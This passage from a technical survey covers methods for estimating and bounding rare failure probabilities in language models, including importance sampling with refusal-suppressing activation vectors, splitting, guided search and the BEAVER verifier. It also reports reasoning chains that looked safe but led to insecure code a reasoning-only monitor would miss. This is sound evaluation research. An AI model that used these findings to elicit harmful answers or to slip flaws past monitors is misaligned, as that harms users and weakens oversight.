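If 1,000 samples contain no failures, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.37 percent at 95 percent confidence. An analyst who decides in advance to report only an upper limit can use α instead of α/2, which lowers the limit to 0.30 percent, or roughly 3/n.

A single failure among the 1,000 samples would change the interval to 0.0025–0.56 percent. Nazeri and colleagues point out that such intervals jump as samples arrive, whereas bounds from a growing tree only get narrower. The analyst should fix the sample size n in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval looks favourable produces wrong results more often than the stated 5 percent.

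If a failure has a probability of one in a million, a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires about three million samples, because 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n reaches 0.95 at n = 2,995,731. Measuring the probability to within about 10 percent requires around 100 failures, which takes about 100 million samples. At 20 tokens per sample and a thousand passes per second, generating them takes 23 days.

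### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different model, the proposal, that fails more often. It then corrects for the change by weighting each failure. If P is the original model, Q the proposal, and h(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n outputs of Q is

(1/n) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)

Suppose a chat model complies with a harmful request once in a thousand times, and a proposal distribution makes every harmful answer 500 times as likely. Half of the answers sampled from the proposal are harmful, and each harmful answer counts as 1/500 of a failure. A hundred samples contain about 50 harmful answers, so the estimated failure rate is about 50 · 0.002 / 100 = 0.001. This estimate is typically off by about 10 percent. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 samples to be as accurate.

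The method fails if the proposal rarely samples some kinds of failure. Suppose the model complies either directly or in the form of a story, with probability 0.0005 each, and the proposal raises the probability of direct answers to 0.5 but lowers that of stories to 0.00001. Almost every run of 100 samples then contains no stories and gives an estimate of about 0.0005, half the true value, with no sign of a problem. About one run in a thousand includes a story, which counts as 50 failures and raises the estimate to about 0.5. These rare overestimates make the average over all runs correct.

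Longer outputs make this worse, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is 1.1, the weight reaches 6.7 after 20 tokens and almost 14,000 after 100. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the weights of sampled failures cannot show whether the proposal covers the failures missing from the sample.

### Estimates for language models

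Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on small transformers with one to four layers. They chose output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, and gave each method 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the network's internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling. The inputs were random and the model always chose its most likely next token, so the results don't show how well importance sampling works for text sampled from a fixed prompt.

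Angell and colleagues studied that case, using as their proposal the tested model with a vector added to its activations to make refusals less likely. To keep the weights moderate, they can mix in the original model's probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. But the plain-sampling estimates used 10,000 samples, which contain only one failure on average at that probability, so they cannot confirm much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² that the method gave for one request.

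Rewording a request could change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested model. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 0.19 in the most harmful version.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues create the proposal by retraining the model's weights, and they need no examples of the failure to start. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently measured probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For events that depend on particular tokens appearing, with probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95 percent of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about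 16 of the true value, which is close enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. The two models they tested are small, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

Jones and colleagues instead forecast the risk from untested prompts. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a test set, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and extend it to a larger number of prompts. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86 percent of the misuse tests. The method does not bound the risk, and it assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test set.

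### Splitting

The splitting method samples from the original model but spends more computation on partial outputs that look likely to fail. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at regular intervals, sort the partial outputs into groups, and copy or discard some of them while keeping each group's total weight the same.

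Suppose 1,000 partial outputs have a weight of 0.001 each, and ten of them look suspicious. The program could continue with 500 copies drawn from the suspicious ten, each with weight 0.00002, and 500 copies drawn from the other 990, each with weight 0.00198. If five of the suspicious copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 · 0.00002 = 0.0001. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the outputs, but a poor grouping can make it less precise than plain sampling.

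*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies a related method to Wu and Hilton's problem. It multiplies the probabilities of reaching each higher score level from the one before. If there are five levels and one sample in ten passes each, the final probability is 10⁻⁵.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on a 33-million-parameter story generator that wrote a toxic continuation of one prompt with probability about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run used 14,336 samples. The gain is the number of plain samples that would give the same precision as one sample from the method.

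| How the program grouped partial stories | Spread between runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| By activations at the latest token, later by toxicity | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| By average activations, later by toxicity | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |

Even the best version has a spread larger than the probability it estimates, so a single run can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The reference value is also uncertain because only about 13 of the roughly one million samples behind it were toxic, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

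For more common failures, splitting seems to offer little advantage over plain sampling. On two kinds of harmful request that Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.6 and 3.8 percent of the time, the splitting estimates varied at least as much as the binomial formula predicts for plain sampling.

Splitting is more robust than importance sampling when the definition of failure changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of failure from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. When they reused the old samples, two methods that use proposals, including the one by Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60 percent too low because the proposals had concentrated on the original failures and missed most of the new ones. The estimate from activation-guided splitting was within about 2 percent of the true value.

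### A guided search with a sound lower bound

Nazeri and colleagues also look for suspicious partial outputs, but use them to decide which branches of the prefix tree to expand. They average the model's activations separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction that indicates harm. The search expands the leaf with the highest score, which depends on how closely the leaf's activations match this direction and on its exact probability. When the oracle classifies a text as harmful, the program adds the text's probability to the lower bound and stops exploring that branch. Half of the budget goes to this search and half to extending promising leaves with their most likely tokens.

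As with any partial tree, the lower bound needs no confidence level. If a misleading direction leads the search to the wrong branches, the bound is lower but still valid.

The table shows five of their experiments. All five use a temperature of 1, the ten most likely tokens at each step, and a budget of 1,000 tokens. In most, the oracle checks for words from a list.

| Model and request | Harmful samples | Clopper–Pearson, 95% | Lower bound from search |
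|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive ingredients | 0 | 0–0.264 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive ingredients | 0 | 0–0.052 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 0 | 0–0.102 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, robbing a bank | 8.6% | 0.024–0.207 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hacking Wi-Fi | 4.7% | 0.006–0.161 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first three rows, the search found harmful outputs that sampling missed. But 1,000 tokens allowed very few samples, and the upper limits of 0.264 and 0.052 correspond to only 12 and about 70 outputs. In the last two rows, where harmful answers are common, sampling gives a far better lower limit. For the bank robbery request, the search's lower limit is almost six million times lower than sampling's, because the probability of harm is spread over a huge number of different texts and the search adds them up one by one.

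A tiny positive lower bound is also weak evidence of a practical risk, since without a top-k cut every text has a positive probability. The harmful texts may be more useful than the bound, because developers could use them for further training. In one experiment, the search found that the model complied after the unlikely opening token "IAA".

The search cannot certify a prompt as safe, because it adds up the probabilities of harmful texts only. Everything it has not explored could still be harmful, so its upper limit on the probability of harm stays at 1. Best-first search lowers this limit by also adding up the probabilities of complete harmless outputs.

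Wadhwa and colleagues implemented this search themselves and compared it with BEAVER, their best-first verifier, on 50 prompts per task. They kept the 10 percent threshold for risky prompts.

| Task and model | Risky, guided search | Risky, BEAVER | Safe, BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 12 | 19 | 10 |
| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 13 | 18 | 11 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 6 | 8 | 22 |
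| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 20 | 47 | 0 |

The guided search did not prove any prompt safe. It used 1.1 to 1.8 times as many forward passes because it scores each new leaf by running the model on it. However, the search was designed to find very rare failures, and a 10 percent threshold does not test that.

### Sampling prompts and bounding each one

A random sample of prompts can extend results for single prompts to a whole population. Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 adversarial prompts for each of their three tasks at random from a population of between 4,096 and 10,000. From BEAVER's verdicts, they computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of the population that BEAVER would prove risky:

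| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

The verdict on each prompt is proved, and only the generalization from the 300 prompts to the population is statistical. The 95 percent confidence applies to each of the 15 intervals separately, not to all of them together. Raising the confidence to 99 percent per interval gives at least 85 percent confidence that all 15 hold, and reduces the lower limits by only one to two percentage points.

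Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the upper limits do not apply to the true share of risky prompts. For Llama-3.3-70B on code, BEAVER proved 155 prompts risky and 25 safe, and left 120 undecided. A second interval, for the share of safe prompts, gives a valid upper limit. With 95 percent confidence, the true share of risky prompts is between 46 and about 95 percent, which is much wider than the range in the table.

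### Sampling the reasoning and bounding the answer

A reasoning model has too many possible chains of reasoning to enumerate, but the answer that follows may be short. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and used BEAVER to bound the probability that the answer after each chain breaks the rule. They then looked for chains that seemed safe but led to a risky answer. A toxicity chain seemed safe if it included a decision to refuse, and a code chain if its last draft passed the security check.

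| Model | Task | Chains that seemed safe | Followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Insecure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Insecure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft in the reasoning stopped before the line where the security flaw usually appears, and the answer then added that line. The code results therefore do not show that the models reversed an earlier choice, but a monitor that read only the reasoning would still have missed the flaw.

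The bounds are certain for each sampled chain, but the percentages depend on which chains the model generated. For R1-Distill, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. Ten prompts are also too few to generalize from.

To bound the overall failure probability for one prompt, an analyst can average the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately over the chains, then widen the interval on each side by a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. For 50 chains and 95 percent confidence, the margin is √(ln 40 / 100) ≈ 0.19, so a precise result needs many more chains.

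Enumeration can also be the wrong way to check the answer itself. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided to refuse in 301 chains, but BEAVER proved the answer safe for only one of them. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and most are too improbable individually for the search to reach. Sampling a few dozen answers would show whether nearly all were refusals.

### Choosing between sampling and enumeration

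With the same number of forward passes, BEAVER gives tighter bounds than sampling on the privacy task, where the output is an email address. Its bounds there were about 0.02 apart after an average of 19 passes, enough to generate only one or two sampled outputs. On the code task, its bounds for Qwen3-4B were still 0.15 apart after about 6,100 passes, enough to generate 191 outputs of 32 tokens. If all 191 were clean, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit would be 1.9 percent, and even if half failed, the interval would be only about 0.15 wide. Sampling therefore gives an interval at least as narrow as BEAVER's on the code task, but with a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

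| Situation | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The model returns only text | Plain sampling | Confidence interval |
| The failure probability is above about 1 percent and outputs are long or varied | Plain sampling | Confidence interval |
| Token probabilities are available and a few thousand outputs carry nearly all the probability | Enumeration | Sound lower and upper bounds |
| The failure probability is below about 10⁻⁴ and the model's weights are available | Importance sampling, or splitting with a tested guide | Estimate that may miss some kinds of failure |
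| The goal is to prove that a rare failure has at least a certain probability | Guided search | Sound lower bound only |
| A long chain of reasoning comes before a short answer | Sample the reasoning, enumerate the answer | Sound bounds per chain, confidence interval overall |

The hardest case is proving that a failure has probability below some small q when outputs are long and varied. Enumeration must bring the unresolved mass below q, which is rarely possible. Plain sampling needs about 3/q outputs with no failures to establish the limit with 95 percent confidence. For q = 10⁻⁶ and 20 tokens per output, that is 60 million forward passes, or about 17 hours at a thousand per second.

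## Judging what a reported result covers

A probability from any of these methods applies only to the process the analyst checked, including its prompt, decoder, maximum length and oracle. It can be correct for that process and still be a poor guide to how the system people use behaves.

### Decoder settings

Gross and colleagues, Spieker and colleagues and Wadhwa and colleagues all use temperature 1 for their main results, whereas applications often lower the temperature or cut unlikely tokens. In their tests of Qwen3-4B with other decoders, Wadhwa and colleagues also counted how many of the 300 prompts per task changed between risky, safe and undecided:

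| Decoder | Changed, insecure code | Changed, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 53 | 17 |
| T = 0.75 | 56 | 30 |
| T = 0.5 | 104 | 63 |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 142 | 93 |
| Greedy | 163 | 126 |

All these counts exceed the variation between identical runs, and most of the changes were from undecided to safe. With T = 0.7 and both cuts, for example, the number of safe code prompts rose from 53 to 189, while risky ones fell only from 103 to 102. But greedy decoding reduced the number of risky toxicity prompts from 52 to 31, so a "risky" verdict at temperature 1 can be wrong for a narrower decoder.

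If a report gives no decoder settings, readers cannot tell which system its figures describe. LLMChecker's threshold α and cap k differ from top-p and top-k sampling because LLMChecker does not rescale the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. Rescaling can multiply a path's probability by up to 1/α per token, which for α = 0.8 is a factor of about 3 over five tokens. The factor can be larger if the cap stops the selection before the kept probabilities add up to α.

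### Output length

Gross and colleagues checked outputs of at most 10 tokens, Spieker and colleagues 20, and Wadhwa and colleagues 16 or 32. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) allowed them up to 32,768 per answer. On competition mathematics, when only the hardware and batch size changed, the length of the same model's greedy answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

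A short output limit can still fit the task. In the privacy test by Wadhwa and colleagues, 16 tokens are enough for every email address on the list. Their code prompts stop just before the line where the security flaw usually appears, so 32 tokens normally cover that line.

If later text cannot undo a failure, the probability of failing within 32 tokens is a lower bound on the failure probability for the whole output. A "risky" verdict therefore holds for longer outputs, but a "safe" one may not. With a constant failure probability of 0.01 percent per token, 0.3 percent of outputs fail within 32 tokens and 39 percent within 5,000. If later text can undo a failure, neither verdict necessarily holds for longer outputs.

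Spieker and colleagues use a TRUNCATED state, which shows the probability that the length limit cuts off an output. LLMChecker and BEAVER treat a text that reaches the limit as complete, so their results don't show this probability. An analyst can estimate it by sampling a few dozen outputs from the deployed system without the limit and counting how many end within it. For reasoning models, an analyst can sample the reasoning and enumerate only the answer.

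### Access to probabilities

Wadhwa and colleagues' method needs the next-token distributions, so they limit it to models with public weights and to developers checking their own models. If an interface returns only text, sampling is the only option.

An interface that returns only the most likely tokens and their probabilities, for example the top 20, is an intermediate case. The probabilities of the other tokens sum to the remainder, so an analyst can still build a truncated tree with valid bounds, but can't raise the cap above k = 20. If 20 tokens cover 97 percent of the probability at each step, the tree covers only 38 percent of the total probability after 32 tokens.

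A report on a commercial model should state how many probabilities the interface returned, the date they were collected, and whether they include the effects of temperature and truncation. If the returned probabilities sum to exactly 1 at every step, the interface or the script has probably rescaled them, in which case the bounds don't account for the probability of the tokens that were left out.

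### Rounding differences between runs

The same model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text on different runs. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 gives 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first. Starting with 1 gives 1, because each small number on its own is too small to change the rounded sum. The order on a graphics processor depends on the batch size, the hardware and the software.

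In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the next word was "know" with probability 49.75 percent and "have" with 43.91 percent. In another run with the same preceding text, both had about 46.6 percent. A single rounding step could explain the difference, because BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and lowering the raw score of "know" by 0.125 produces this change.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) repeated each of its tests 50 times on four models and four types of processor. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90 percent of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and negligible near 0 and 1, and it grew with batch size.

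For rare failures, however, the relative error matters. Fu and colleagues found that the raw scores varied about equally for likely and unlikely tokens. If a token has probability 10⁻⁶, changing its score by 0.125 changes that probability by about 13 percent. Five such changes in the same direction along a path would nearly double the path's probability. An estimate of one in a million would still have the right order of magnitude, but its second significant digit would be unreliable.

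In Yuan and colleagues' tests, using 32-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation in benchmark accuracy. Another remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but *DiFR* (2025) notes that this gives identical results only with the same model, software and device. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combine both remedies in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. In all seven of their test cases, the linear layers, which do most of the computation, gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia processors. Their method does not cover the attention layers, so it does not guarantee identical probabilities for the whole model.

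Some output differences that appear to come from hardware are caused by a change in the prompt. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, so the prompt changes if a test runs past midnight. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone changed the outputs for up to 37.6 percent of prompts.

An analyst can find out how many digits of a result are reliable by building the tree twice with different batch sizes and comparing the results. Publishing the finished chain lets others repeat the model checking exactly, even if their hardware gives slightly different probabilities.

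### One text, several token sequences

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but the model can also generate "Tok", "en" and "s". According to *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, 52 token sequences spell the word, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of spellings generally grows exponentially with the length of the text.

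The tokenizer always splits the same text into the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical spelling. For most English text, this spelling has nearly all the probability, but there are exceptions. For "tongueless", Gemma puts 47 percent of the word's probability on the canonical spelling and 52 percent on "tongue" plus "less". For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical spelling has 0.04 percent and another spelling has 99.5 percent. A script that multiplies only the probabilities of the canonical tokens would underestimate the probability of "Hypnopaturist" by a factor of 2,500.

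Long outputs also often contain an unusual spelling somewhere. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that allowing only canonical spellings improves three Llama 3 models' predictions by 0.8 to 1.5 bits per text. This implies that only about 35 to 57 percent of the models' unprompted outputs are canonical throughout. The share falls with length, up to about 256 tokens. Many of the unusual spellings reported in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* were in code or in languages other than English.

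The model checker adds up the probabilities of the paths for every way of splitting a word into tokens, so the result is correct if the oracle checks the decoded text. An oracle that searches for particular token numbers can miss a forbidden word that is split in an unusual way. Readers can look for this problem in the oracle's code, or test the oracle on the same word split in several ways.

### When an oracle can judge unfinished text

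An oracle can safely reject an unfinished text only if every continuation would also fail. Spieker and colleagues' format rules meet this condition. Accepting a text early is safe only if every continuation would pass.

Suppose a privacy check forbids the address jo@firm.com, and a verifier rejects a text as soon as this address appears. The next token could extend it to jo@firm.com.au, a different address that the check allows. If the shorter address appears with probability 0.20 and is extended to the longer one three quarters of the time, the true failure probability is 0.05. The verifier counts all 0.20 as failures, so its upper bound on the probability of an acceptable output is 0.80, although the true value is 0.95. With a risk threshold of 10 percent, it would wrongly report the prompt as proven risky.

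Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this by checking privacy only on complete outputs. They apply their toxicity rule to every prefix, which makes early rejection valid. This is stricter than scoring only the finished text, so the resulting failure rates are not comparable with those of an ordinary benchmark. For code, they assume that once an output matches a security rule, it will still match whatever follows. This assumption can be tested by letting the model continue some rejected prefixes and running the oracle on the finished texts. If the oracle accepts any of them, the assumption is false.

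### Auditing one published result

Gross and colleagues had Gemma-2B continue the words "Our story" and asked for the probability that the text stays readable throughout:

`P=? [ G readability>5997 ]`

The result was 0.0158 with α = 0.6, k = 3 and L = 10. The readability measure is the Flesch Reading Ease score, on which plain English scores about 60, so 5997 is presumably 59.97 multiplied by 100.

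The size of the Gemma-2B chain does not fit these settings. Its 3,906 states and 7,030 transitions imply 781 expanded prefixes with an average of five successors each, but k = 3 allows at most four (three tokens and a sink). The counts exactly match a tree of depth five with five successors per expanded state. The corresponding chain for Llama 2 averages 3.5 successors, which is possible. Either the settings or the counts for Gemma-2B must be wrong.

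If the settings are right, the tree is guaranteed to keep only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent, of the probability, and even this requires that three tokens always reach 60 percent. Nearly all the probability could be in sinks, so the result depends on their placeholder score, whose value the published algorithm leaves open:

| Placeholder score | Text that enters a sink | Meaning of 0.0158 |
|---|---|---|
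| 5997 or less | Counts as unreadable | Lower bound |
| Above 5997 | Counts as readable if it was readable until then | Upper bound |

The reported 0.0158 is probably a lower bound. "Our story" itself scores about 78, so with a high placeholder, all the probability cut at the first step would count as readable. The result could then be 0.0158 only if that step cut at most 1.58 percent. Three tokens would have to hold over 98 percent of the probability for the next token, which is unlikely after such an open-ended beginning. If 0.0158 is a lower bound, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.0158 to nearly 1.

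If sinks count as unreadable, a model that spreads its probability over more tokens tends to get a lower result, however readable its text is. Gemma-2B's result and Llama 2's result of 0.0000 therefore do not show which model writes more readable text, although Gross and colleagues conclude that Gemma-2B's text is slightly more readable.

The operator G also applies the test to every unfinished text. "Our story illustrates" scores about 35 and fails, although "Our story illustrates how we all met in the old town" scores 88. Applying the test only at the last step, as in the copyright query, would avoid this.

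With the labels "unresolved" for sinks and "readable" for passing texts, two queries give the bounds for the original question:

- `P=? [ G ("readable" & !"unresolved") ]` gives the lower bound.
- `P=? [ G ("readable" | "unresolved") ]` gives the upper bound.
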